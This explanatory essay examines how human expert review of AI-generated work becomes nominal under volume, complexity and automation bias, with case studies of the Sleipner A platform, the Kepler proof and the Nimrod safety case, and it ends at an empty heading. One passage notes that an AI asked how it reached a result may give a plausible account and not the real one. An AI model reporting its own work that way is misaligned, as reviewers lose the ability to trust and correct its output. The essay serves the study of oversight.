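# Expert review of AI work that is too complex to follow

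## How expert review works and how it becomes nominal

In expert review, someone competent to judge a piece of work examines it before other people rely on it. Referees read a mathematical proof before a journal prints it, a second engineer checks the calculations for a bridge, and a radiologist rereads a scan first read by a colleague or a machine. Most people who depend on the result could not check it themselves, so they rely on the reviewer's approval.

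AI systems now produce much of this work, and organisations that use them usually have a human expert approve it at the end. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when their judgement or a rule calls for it, to reduce the risks of using the system. To intervene, a person must understand the work well enough to see that something is wrong, and have the power to change it. Understanding fails first when a proof runs to hundreds of pages, or when a team receives more code in a week than it can read in a month, but the experts may keep approving the work.

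### What an approval certifies

An approval should mean that someone competent looked closely enough to find a serious error if there was one. What counts as an error depends on the question the reviewer asked. *Internal correctness* means that the steps of a document, proof or program follow from its assumptions and stated requirements. *Fit with reality* means that those assumptions and requirements match the machine, patient, process or question the work is about.

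Suppose a planner checks that a railway timetable never puts two trains at the same platform at the same minute or gives a driver two trains at once. The timetable passes, but the 10:00 arrival is due out again at 10:04, and the cleaners need fifteen minutes. Rereading the timetable more carefully will not reveal the fault, because none of its entries conflict. Somebody has to know how long cleaning takes. Once the planner adds the fifteen minutes to the requirements, the fault becomes an internal inconsistency that a simple program can find.

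*Human gold standards are built, not given*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, gives an example closer to AI. A chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because its rules are right, and another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the date. The label "human-reviewed" would apply in both cases. Agreement between reviewers is also weak evidence that an answer is good, since five reviewers who share a misunderstanding will all agree. An *independent check*, one that does not share the assumptions, data or method of the work it tests, is more useful here. For the timetable, that would be a trial morning at the depot rather than a review by a second planner with the same rulebook.

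Software can do some of the internal checking. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It certifies one exact sentence in that language, called the *formal statement*. People still have to decide whether that sentence expresses the question they meant to settle.

*Nominal review* is review in which an expert gives and records approval without having examined the work closely enough to find its errors. Review can be nominal even when the work is good. A reviewer who reads closely and misses an error has failed in a different way, though the recorded approval looks the same. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more AI-written material than they can read, describes overloaded reviewers who go on approving at the usual pace. They pass some submissions in batches and judge others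 by the applicant's reputation, and the institution appears to outsiders to function.

### What makes work hard to follow

Length is the most obvious obstacle. A reviewer on page 310 of a four-hundred-page safety file has to remember the pipe temperature assumed on page 12.

Dependencies between parts can make work harder to review than extra pages do. Naito gives the example of patent examination. The examiner compares each claim (a numbered sentence stating what the patent would protect) with each earlier document that the application cites, so the work of comparison grows with the product of the two counts. Three claims and five documents require 15 comparisons, while fifty claims and eighty documents require 4,000. Naito has not tested this relationship against recorded review times, but the paper cites an earlier study of more than 200,000 European applications, which found that additional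 claims lengthened examination. Dependencies also make software harder to review, though they are harder to count. Programmers usually review one *pull request* (a change proposed for merging into the main code) at a time. A pull request that changes ten lines can be harder to judge than one that changes a thousand if much of the program relies on those ten lines.

A subtler problem is that a person reading AI-generated text has to work out whether each passage reports a fact, draws an inference or offers an opinion, because each calls for a different test. Someone reading a thermometer doesn't have to do this, since they know beforehand that the number is a temperature. Naito expects sorting passages this way to stay laborious even as models become more accurate, because a general-purpose system can produce any of the three at any point.

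Volume also overwhelms reviewers, even when each item is easy to review. In *Like drinking from a firehose*, Tate and Yang write that someone with an AI tool can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, while the expert who receives it takes hours to read, correct and rewrite it. The two academics, who had held a panel discussion with people from industry, estimate that the writer once did about 80 per cent of the work on an advanced draft but now does less than 20 per cent, leaving the rest to the reviewer. They give no measurements for these shares, so the figures are best read as practitioners' impressions.

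### People left to watch a machine

Psychologists described much of the difficulty long before language models were used at work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and flight decks, where automatic controllers had taken over from human operators. Designers who saw operators as unreliable automated whatever they could. The operators kept the tasks that the designers did not know how to automate, and also had to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed.

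People do both jobs badly, and Bainbridge explains why. Skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a controller may be a beginner again when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people easily recall only what they recall often. Vigilance experiments had also shown that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. A classic way to enforce attention was to make the operator keep a log, but, as Bainbridge observed, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Reviewers can likewise initial a page without noticing what it says.

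Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses the computer because human judgement was not adequate to the job, the operator has no clear grounds for rejecting a decision. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". If people had to monitor the details, she thought, the computer would have to use methods and a pace that they could follow, even if that made it less efficient.

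Not all of this applies to someone reading a document. A plant operator has to respond to a process as it runs, whereas a referee can put a proof down and return to it later. The half-hour limit applies to watching for rare signals, which is only part of what a reader does. The loss of skill carries over almost unchanged, as does the problem of judging a machine that people adopted because its judgement was better than theirs.

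*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from the machine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found the bias in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented it.

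It is less clear how much overwork is to blame. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* gives some reason to doubt the second condition. In that experiment, 120 medical students prescribed for nine simulated patients with correct computer support, incorrect support or none. Compared with no support, correct support cut the prescribing errors they overlooked by 38 to 47 per cent, depending on the difficulty of the case, and incorrect support raised them by 25 to 33 per cent. Harder cases and interruptions did not alter the bias. These were students in a simulation, and real wards may differ, but the result is a reason not to assume that fewer interruptions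 would eliminate automation bias.

### How the checking stops

Evidence from working institutions suggests that a shortage of time weakens expert review. When patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. Frakes and Wasserman, whose study Naito cites, found that these promotions led to less searching, more grants and patents of lower average validity. The reduced time seems a more likely explanation than examiners becoming worse at their jobs when promoted.

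The evidence on fluent text is thinner. People tend to judge text true when it is easy to read, and language models write fluently whether or not they are accurate. In an earlier preprint, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), Naito hypothesizes that someone who reads AI output all day comes to treat its regular style as the standard for what is normal, and so stops noticing small distortions in it, even while paying attention. The hypothesis draws on theories of how the brain predicts its input, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

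People also learn to stop checking after long runs of correct output. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. Each satisfactory use can widen the gap, and severe failures may be too rare to close it. The paper is conceptual and offers a schematic curve rather than data, but it is consistent with an experimental finding, cited by Naito, that people searching images disproportionately miss rare targets. A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but reviewers may be more likely to miss each one.

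A reviewer of AI work also has no human author to question. Ng and Ng, in *Human in the loop*, a newspaper column, point out that professional review used to involve two people, so the reviewer could ask the preparer how a figure came about. When AI prepares the work, the reviewer can still ask, but the answer is another generated output, which may describe a plausible way to reach the result rather than the way the AI reached it. Ng and Ng compare the reviewer to a chef who must approve a finished dish without having seen the kitchen. The comparison is too strong for a proof or a program, where anyone with enough time can read the steps. Even there, a human author could have told the reviewer which steps they had doubts about.

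Review can also become nominal more slowly, as people lose skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) uses the phrase "compliance theatre" for what remains when people have lost the ability to overrule a decision and the knowledge to weigh the data. Tate and Yang describe how this could happen in an organisation. Overloaded experts resign, and the junior colleagues who replace them are readier to trust AI-generated content and sign it off quickly. Employers are also hiring fewer juniors, so it is unclear where the next expert reviewers will come from. Bainbridge recorded the same concern in 1983, that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators.

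Pressure to approve comes largely from the savings that justified the AI system. A senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang of a plan to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. The reviewers who remain become the bottleneck, and sometimes they "let it go". Making reviewers personally responsible may not make them more careful, although legal duties to review rest partly on the hope that it will. *Check the box!* tested this in an experiment where people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who checked less picked fewer of the right applicants, but giving participants responsibility for the decision did not make them check more. Telling them about the system's errors led to somewhat more checking but objectively no better choices. Kasneci and Kasneci call oversight nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority,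 and responsibility does little to help a reviewer in that position.

### The arithmetic of capacity

Naito reduces the problem of time to one condition:

V × L ≤ C

In a given period, V items arrive, each needs L hours of expert review at the required depth, and experts have C hours available for checking at that depth. C is the *review capacity*. When V × L is larger than C, reviewers must leave some items unread or read them less thoroughly. Naito calls this condition "an uncalibrated hypothesis", and the caution is deserved because nobody has fitted it to the records of a real office and L varies with fatigue and practice. Naito also confines it to fields where no mechanical check can settle correctness and where anyone may submit. The paper is mainly about growth in the load over years and limits on submissions, but the condition is just as useful for a single week.

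Suppose a team has 40 reviewer hours for 100 documents that each need 2 hours of review, or 200 hours in total. The reviewers could spend 24 minutes on each document, or they could read 20 properly and sign the other 80 unread, and the log would show 100 approvals in both cases.

How this affects errors depends on the *detection rate*, the share of errors that a reviewer finds. As an example, we can compare a small, careful operation with a large, hurried one, assuming that 2 per cent of items contain an error in both.

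| | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 100 | 1,000 |
| Items with an error (2%) | 2 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 1.8 | 4 |
| Errors missed | 0.2 | 16 |

The number of errors caught more than doubles, while the number missed rises eightyfold. A manager who sees only the caught errors will conclude that review is doing more good than before. A detection rate of 20 per cent is plausible. Reviewers who read a fifth of the items properly, find 90 per cent of the errors in those and approve the rest without checking them catch 18 per cent of errors overall.

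Many organisations would look instead at the *override rate*, the share of AI outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects. In the example, this rate falls from 1.8 to 0.4 per cent if reviewers change only the items in which they find an error. The manager may conclude that the AI has improved, and could not tell from these records if that were wrong, because careful reviewers who catch 90 per cent of errors would also override 0.4 per cent of items if the AI made errors in about 0.44 per cent of them.

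Telling these situations apart requires knowing how many errors the work contained to begin with. A *planted error* is a known error that an auditor adds to the work to measure how many errors reviewers find. If the auditor plants 50 and the reviewers find 10, their detection rate is about 20 per cent, whatever the AI system's own error rate, provided that the planted errors resemble the real ones. An arithmetic error planted in a timetable tests whether reviewers check the arithmetic, but not whether they would have asked about the cleaners. Naito recommends periodic audits with planted errors. Bainbridge warned that a related idea, artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep its operators alert, would make the operators stop trusting the system. An auditor can reduce that risk by telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted, and must remove the 40 undiscovered ones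 before anybody uses the work.

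## The Sleipner platform and the Kepler proof: two computer calculations before AI

Two groups of experts had to judge computer calculations that nobody could follow from beginning to end. In the late 1980s, a group of engineers reviewed a calculation of the forces in the concrete base of a Norwegian gas platform. They approved the design, and the base sank before it reached the gas field. About ten years later, a panel of mathematicians examined a proof about the densest way to pack spheres, part of which was a computer calculation. The panel declined to certify the proof, although it turned out to be right.

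### The sinking of Sleipner A

Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company, ordered the base of Sleipner A from Norwegian Contractors, which had already built eleven others of the same type. The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which rose as shafts to carry the deck. The small triangular gaps between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top, so they filled with seawater when the base was lowered. The water then pressed on walls that had no water on the other side.

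The walls had to bear their heaviest load before the platform left the fjord. To fit the deck, the builders had to lower the base until it was almost submerged, about 20 metres deeper than it would sit in use, and float the deck over it. On 23 August 1991, they were lowering the base in the Gandsfjord near Stavanger and had about 5 metres to go when a tricell wall gave way. The base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. All 22 people on board escaped. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

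Because the structure had to float, its designers could not simply thicken the walls as a precaution, as they could have on land. Designers of such platforms therefore used low safety factors and relied on their calculations to be accurate within a small margin. They specified outer cell walls 490 millimetres thick rather than 500.

### How the computer understated the force

The equations for stress in a large structure with curved walls are too hard to solve exactly, so engineers use *finite element analysis*. They divide the structure into small blocks, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. A program calculates how far each node moves under a given load, then uses those movements to estimate the stress inside each element. A finer pattern of elements, or mesh, usually gives a better approximation but takes more computer time. The Sleipner model had 23,000 elements.

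The important quantity for the tricell walls was the shear force, which tends to slide one slice of a wall past the next. Under even water pressure it is zero at the middle of the wall and grows steadily towards the two ends. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise for engineers who use such software, shows how a coarse mesh can give the wrong shear force. The program evaluates stress at only a few points along the wall, none of them at the end. If the elements are rectangular, the values at those points are correct averages, and an engineer can extend the line through them to the end of the wall. If the elements are distorted, the values are no longer correct averages. With a mesh like the one the designers had used, the shear was wrong by about 48 per cent at the point of evaluation, and by 62 per cent if an engineer took that value for the maximum.

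The mesh in the tricells had become coarser during the design. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), a study based on company records and interviews with the engineers, describes how this happened. The team found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. Thicker walls would have added weight, so the team filled in the sharp corners of the tricells with a little concrete, which shortened the walls. In the model, this added a triangular element in each corner and reduced the number of elements along the wall from six to four. Colleagues thought it was a smart solution.

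The usual figure for the error, 47 per cent, comes from Statoil's own inquiry. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reported the inquiry's finding that the calculated shear forces were only 53 per cent of the correct values, which means the real forces were almost 1.9 times those the designers used. Later accounts differ slightly, with NAFEMS putting the error at about 45 per cent and Wackers at about 43.

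The designers also overestimated how much shear the wall could bear. They used a formula from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977 that, according to Collins and colleagues, greatly overstated how much the compression in the wall added to its shear strength. Collins and colleagues express the consequences as heads of water, meaning the depth of water that would produce a given pressure on the wall.

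| Head of water | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 62 m | Failure according to the analysis made after the accident |
| 65 m | Estimated head at which the wall did fail |
| 70 m | Load that the wall had to carry safely |
| 105 m | Lowest acceptable failure point, with a safety factor of 1.5 |
| 120 m | Failure according to the code formula |

The last two rows suggest that correcting the force alone might not have saved the platform, since a wall expected to hold until 120 metres would have passed a requirement of 105. Statoil's inquiry reached a similar view for different reasons. It concluded that the corner where the walls met needed its own detailed analysis, and that even correct forces from the main calculation would not have produced a correct design. So the designers had both a faulty calculation and a rule that did not describe the concrete. Someone who checked only whether the designers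 had applied the rule properly would have found no error in that step.

Collins and Vecchio at the University of Toronto, whom the engineering firm Olav Olsen hired after the accident, got the figure of 62 metres from their first computer run. They already knew which wall had failed, and the 65 metres is itself an estimate, so the match is less impressive than a forecast would have been. However, Norwegian Contractors also had eight full-scale sections built and loaded, and these tests confirmed the engineers' explanation, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). The Toronto analysis also used finite elements, but with a model of concrete that the university had developed from its own experiments. Further runs indicated that the wall would have held about 20 metres more water if the steel ties through it had continued higher up, or if certain bars had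 been half a metre longer. The wall would then have survived in the fjord, but still without the required margin.

### How the design passed review

Statoil's staff had spent many hours reviewing designs for earlier platforms. Oil prices fell sharply in 1985 and 1986, and for Sleipner the company cut those hours and relied more on the quality assurance of its contractor, Norwegian Contractors, which wrote a manual that met the national standard. An inquiry report by Jersin and Søreide, which Wackers quotes, later found that the standard was not "particularly well suited for engineering tasks of this type".

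Norwegian regulations also required an outside verifier. Statoil hired Veritec, which had done the main calculation for several earlier platforms. Veritec was to examine only the documents Statoil selected, and Statoil issued a work order for each selection. The printed report of the analysis, which went through the final design reviews, showed only some of the results. Many of the others went straight to Olav Olsen as data files for use in designing the steel.

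Veritec still came close to finding the fault. Its reports expressed concern about long, narrow elements in the mesh. In response, the design team had two consultants examine the irregular elements one by one. According to a handbook the team used, elements could be skewed by up to 45 degrees, and those in the tricells were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees. One consultant also found that reviewers had approved similar elements on an earlier platform, Gullfaks C. The consultants recommended changes elsewhere, and the team left the tricells as they were.

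Neither reason really answered Veritec's concern, which was the length of the elements relative to their width. A limit on angles does not settle that. The Gullfaks elements were in the domes on top of the cells, where the forces may differ from those in a tricell wall. Someone reading this exchange in the file could easily think the team had dealt with the concern.

Gudmestad (2019), in *Management of Challenges During the Construction of Offshore Facilities*, also describes two missed opportunities to catch the error. The verifier proposed a separate finite element analysis of the critical regions, but Statoil refused to pay for it, to save money. The design team also skipped a standard internal check, which compares the computed stresses with those from simplified beam calculations. Both omissions are hard to excuse, because an earlier platform, Statfjord A, had leaked at the same kind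 of joint, and the early design report for Sleipner had called for very thorough reviews there.

Engineers checked some results by hand, at places the software had flagged as critical. Because the software had understated the force in the tricell walls and overstated their strength, it did not flag the ends of those walls. The manual checks may have been competent, but the engineers chose where to check using the same calculation they were meant to test.

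The review of the tricells was largely nominal. People with relevant expertise looked at the mesh, and one of them raised a pertinent doubt, but the project approved the tricell walls without the two checks most likely to expose the wrong force. Jersin and Søreide concluded that the parties had not properly implemented their quality systems and that the design reviews had "obviously not functioned as intended".

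Wackers disputes that the team made an error. He argues that no rule banned irregular elements, that the engineers used judgement at each step, and that flaws in a wall are much easier to see once investigators know it has broken. He also points out that the inquiries had reasons to look for a specific mistake, because Statoil needed to rebuild quickly and the lawyers had decided to concentrate on one contractor. Some of his own evidence also comes from people with a stake in the dispute, including a report that the design team wrote in answer to accusations during the liability dispute. His account persuasively explains why the approvals seemed reasonable at the time, but the calculated force was still wrong, and the engineers could have found that out without hindsight.

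### A calculation on one sheet of paper

The check needs only the load on the wall and the fact that something must hold the wall up. Take a horizontal strip of a tricell wall, one metre high, and treat it as a beam supported at both ends. Water presses evenly along it. By symmetry each end carries half the load, so the shear force at an end is

V = p × L / 2

where p is the pressure and L the length of the strip between its supports. In NAFEMS's simplified model, L is 5 metres. Under a 65-metre head, water presses on each square metre with the weight of about 65 tonnes, which makes 325 tonnes on the strip and about 162 at each end. If a computer gave 53 per cent of that, the two ends together would be holding up 172 tonnes, and the other 153 would be resting on nothing.

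Seeing that this is impossible requires no knowledge of the mesh. The simple beam gives only a safe upper limit for the bending in the wall, which depends on how stiff the corners are, but the shear it gives is exact for this model. NAFEMS also shows that an engineer could have found the right shear in the computer's own output, because the forces at the nodes balance the load however coarse the mesh is. The errors were in the stresses inside the elements.

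The sum would not have revealed the fault in the code formula, and an engineer who trusted that formula might have approved the corrected wall. Still, a discrepancy of nearly a factor of two at a joint that had leaked on an earlier platform would have been a strong reason to examine the corner properly.

The engineers designed the replacement base by hand, with the slide-rule techniques of twenty years earlier, because finding and correcting the flaws in the software would take time and lost gas production was worth perhaps $1 million a day. By the time the new computer results arrived, they had completed the design and the builders had finished most of the base. The deck went on successfully in April 1993. Collins and colleagues concluded that engineers can always get most of the important quantities for such a structure from fairly simple hand calculations, and should always do so. *Lessons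 to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), a conference paper from the research institute SINTEF, recommended more teaching of basic structural mechanics, and commercial software that warns users about likely errors.

Formal review of a large platform could work. Norwegian Contractors was building the much taller Troll platform for Shell in the same years, and an independent company reviewed all the design calculations. A separate group with access to every document studied the risks of construction. Late in the work, Gudmestad reports, the verification company warned that some plastic pipes inside the base could shear off and flood it while it was submerged. The estimated probability that one or more of the larger pipes would do so was 26 per cent. The project completed and installed the platform successfully. The recent loss of Sleipner must have made such warnings easier to raise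 and harder to reject.

### The Kepler referees

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of identical spheres in ordinary space is denser than the way shops pile oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Johannes Kepler suggested this in 1611. Few mathematicians doubted it, but they had already seen one attempt to prove it fail. Wu-Yi Hsiang published a proof of about 100 pages in 1993, and readers soon found errors that most of them considered fatal.

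In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, with about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs, data and results. The conjecture is hard to prove because spheres can be arranged in infinitely many ways. The text reduces the problem to a finite one by showing that any packing denser than the pile of oranges would have to contain one of a limited number of local patterns. One program lists these patterns as graphs, which are diagrams of points and connecting lines. Another proves a large set of inequalities about distances and angles. The last uses linear programming, a standard way to find the largest value a quantity can take under given constraints, to show that none of the listed patterns gives a denser packing.

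A reader has to accept the text and the computations together. If the text leaves out a type of pattern, the proof is incomplete even if the computations on the other types are correct, and a mistake in a program can invalidate the proof even if the text is sound. There was no check comparable to the beam calculation for the Sleipner wall, because the proof had to show that no arrangement of spheres is denser than the one Kepler proposed.

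Hales submitted the work to the *Annals of Mathematics*, which appointed a panel of twelve referees under Gábor Fejes Tóth. Much of the review took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest, and it also included some computer experiments. In 2003 the panel reported that it was 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. In a letter reproduced in a chapter published by the National Academies, the editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees would never be able to certify the proof because "they have run out of energy". MacPherson wondered whether a clearer manuscript might have led them to a definite answer.

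The 99 per cent was the referees' expert judgement, based on what they had managed to check. They had not measured how many errors they tended to miss, so the figure is not a detection rate. According to an account on the Cambridge University Press blog, they had gone through many parts carefully and found no errors, but had lacked the time and energy to verify everything.

The *Annals* published a shortened version of the proof in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the full version in 2006. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) has a part on errors in the original, including more than ten pages on biconnected graphs (those that stay in one piece when any one point is taken away). The theorem survived the corrections, but the referees had good reason to stop at 99 per cent certainty.

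### What Flyspeck checked

In January 2003 Hales announced a project to have proof assistants check every step of the proof. He called it Flyspeck, a word that contains the initials F, P and K, for "formal proof of Kepler".

A proof assistant cannot simply accept the output of an ordinary program. If a proof depends on a list of patterns that a program produced, someone has to prove formally that the list is complete, which usually amounts to proving that the program is correct. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow were the first to do this, for one of the major pieces of code. The written argument needed as much attention, because a proof assistant can't fill in a step that an author calls obvious, as a human reader can. Hales therefore rewrote the text substantially with the formal version in mind.

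Hales estimated at the start that the project would need about twenty years of work. It finished in August 2014, after more than eleven years. Researchers wrote doctoral theses on each of the three main pieces of code, and a conference in Hanoi in 2009 turned the project into a large international collaboration. The official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), appeared in the journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* in 2017. Its editor, Henry Cohn, recalled in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) that the original referees had thought the proof "seemed to work".

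After all that, a reader no longer has to trust twelve tired people, or Hales's original programs. Some things still need trust. One is the formal statement. In ordinary notation, it considers spheres of radius 1 that do not overlap, and counts the centres that lie within a distance r of a fixed point. For every packing there must be some constant c such that, for all r of at least 1, this number is no more than

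πr³/√18 + cr²

The first term is what a density of 74 per cent permits. The second allows for irregularities near the boundary and matters less as r grows. A mathematician can compare these few lines and the definitions behind them with Kepler's question in an afternoon.

People also have to trust the small core program in each proof assistant that checks whether each step is valid, and the computer that runs it. Flyspeck used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The plan in 2009 was to put the whole proof into one, but the finished version takes the list of patterns from Isabelle into HOL Light as an assumption. People therefore have to check that the list means the same thing in both. That is a far smaller job than refereeing the original proof, and a different person can repeat it.

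### Recorded doubt and recorded approval

The referees on the Kepler panel reported how confident they were and that they had not finished checking the proof, so anyone who wanted to rely on it knew that it needed more work. The Sleipner file contained approvals from the contractor, the verifier and the client, but an engineer who received the drawings could not tell from those approvals that nobody had done the beam check, or that Statoil had turned down a separate analysis of the joints.

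It was easier for the mathematicians to be candid because the *Annals* had no commercial deadline and could wait. Statoil had promised its customers gas by 1 October 1993, and every extra review cost money and time. Yet Statoil's doubt would have been easier to resolve. An engineer could have recalculated the force on the tricell wall in a morning, whereas a large team needed more than a decade to remove the referees' last one per cent of doubt.

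## Safety documents: the Nimrod aircraft and nuclear applications drafted with AI

Many decisions about dangerous equipment rest on a *safety case*, a long written argument that no program can check from beginning to end the way a proof assistant can check a proof. By early 2005 the UK Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers in the United States have since begun to use AI to draft safety documents for nuclear reactors.

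### How a safety case works

*DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems to be easier to certify, quotes the usual definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The use and environment matter because an aircraft may be safe on ordinary flights but unsafe when refuelling in the air.

A safety document usually starts with a broad claim, such as "this aircraft is safe to fly", and divides it into smaller ones, such as "fuel cannot catch fire in this compartment". It supports each small claim with evidence, which might be a drawing, a test result or a service record. Many safety documents show the whole argument as a tree, in a style known as goal-structured notation. A reader can test the argument's internal correctness by following the branches to see whether any claim lacks support. The tree can't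 show whether the argument fits reality, for example whether a drawing used as evidence still matches the aircraft.

### A hot duct among fuel pipes

The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the loss of XV230. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he traced the fire to three design changes. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them. British Aerospace added the SCP duct in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

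The ducts, which could reach 400 degrees, passed through a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management*, the cross-feed duct ran close to the fuel pipes and through the bottom of the bay, where leaking fuel could pool. The pipes were crowded and contorted, with many couplings that could leak. Refuelling in flight made a leak more likely because the tank's pressure relief valves could open. The bay had no fire suppression system, and the crew could not reach it.

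Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot duct lit the fuel. He was less sure where the fuel came from, but thought the most likely source was an overflow during refuelling, and the next most likely a leaking coupling. The coroner had reached a different view. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, said that the cause "will never finally be determined" (quoted in *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Some doubt is reasonable, since most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it. But this doubt barely affects a judgement of the safety case, because every explanation that Haddon-Cave considered viable involved fuel beside the same hot duct.

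### How the fatal hazard became "tolerable"

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's, which had already begun, lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

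The Nimrod safety case was meant to list everything that could destroy the aircraft, assess how serious and how likely each hazard was, and reduce the risks that were too high. The list included the danger from the hot ducts as Hazard H73, so somebody had noticed the right part of the aircraft. The failure came afterwards, in the assessment.

The review found that BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some hazards, including H73, were in both groups. For many of the open hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation that somebody do further work. At handover meetings in 2004 its representatives gave the impression that they had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave concluded that they deliberately did not disclose how many hazards they had left open.

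The project team signed off the work and then rated the outstanding risks itself, classing H73 as "Tolerable". The ministry's own team therefore made the most important rating, although Haddon-Cave later said in a speech that the ministry had entirely outsourced the safety case.

A team can rate a catastrophic fire as tolerable only if it believes the fire is very unlikely. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", Army Technology reported. He also said that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". A team may accept such a design because nothing has gone wrong yet. Haddon-Cave found that people on the project widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

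A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a catastrophic fire. If fires occur at random at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is

e^(−300,000 × r)

With one fire every 100,000 hours, the exponent is −3 and the chance is about 5 per cent. The record therefore makes a much higher rate unlikely, but a fleet that flew 10,000 hours a year could still be losing an aircraft every ten years on average, which few people would call improbable. The calculation also assumes that the aircraft stayed the same, but the Nimrods were ageing and gained a refuelling system halfway through the 30 years.

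The fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, an SCP duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The rupture was direct evidence about the hazard the team was rating, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call".

### How the adviser came to endorse it

QinetiQ's task was to give the project team an independent opinion, but it never clarified what that role involved. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off the work without having read any of the BAE Systems reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry looking back on the review, Haddon-Cave said that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".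 The project team had not read the reports carefully, had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the work, and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

This was a plain case of nominal review. The reports may have been tedious, but a reader without rare expertise could have seen that 40 per cent of the hazards were open, probably just by counting the entries. BAE Systems misled its customer about this, which partly excuses the people who sat through the presentation, but the purpose of an independent adviser is to avoid depending on what the supplier says. QinetiQ was a separate company with separate staff, but its approval was not an independent check because it relied on BAE Systems' description of the work.

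The project team was also under pressure to save money. The ministry's logistics organisation aimed to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years, and *The Nimrod Review* describes a shift in priorities towards financial targets at the expense of airworthiness. A 1998 report on the Nimrod fleet had already warned of low staffing, declining experience and overstretch. These conditions help explain why a junior manager ended up with the task, though they don't explain as well why nobody at QinetiQ opened the reports.

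Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Careful engineers would very likely have recognised the danger, given the layout of the bay and the history of leaks. It is harder to know whether the ministry would then have paid for a repair or grounded the fleet, because it had not done enough about other warnings. Some critics reject other parts of his account. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a critic's website, disputes when he says the failings began and whom he blames.

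### Paper that replaces thinking

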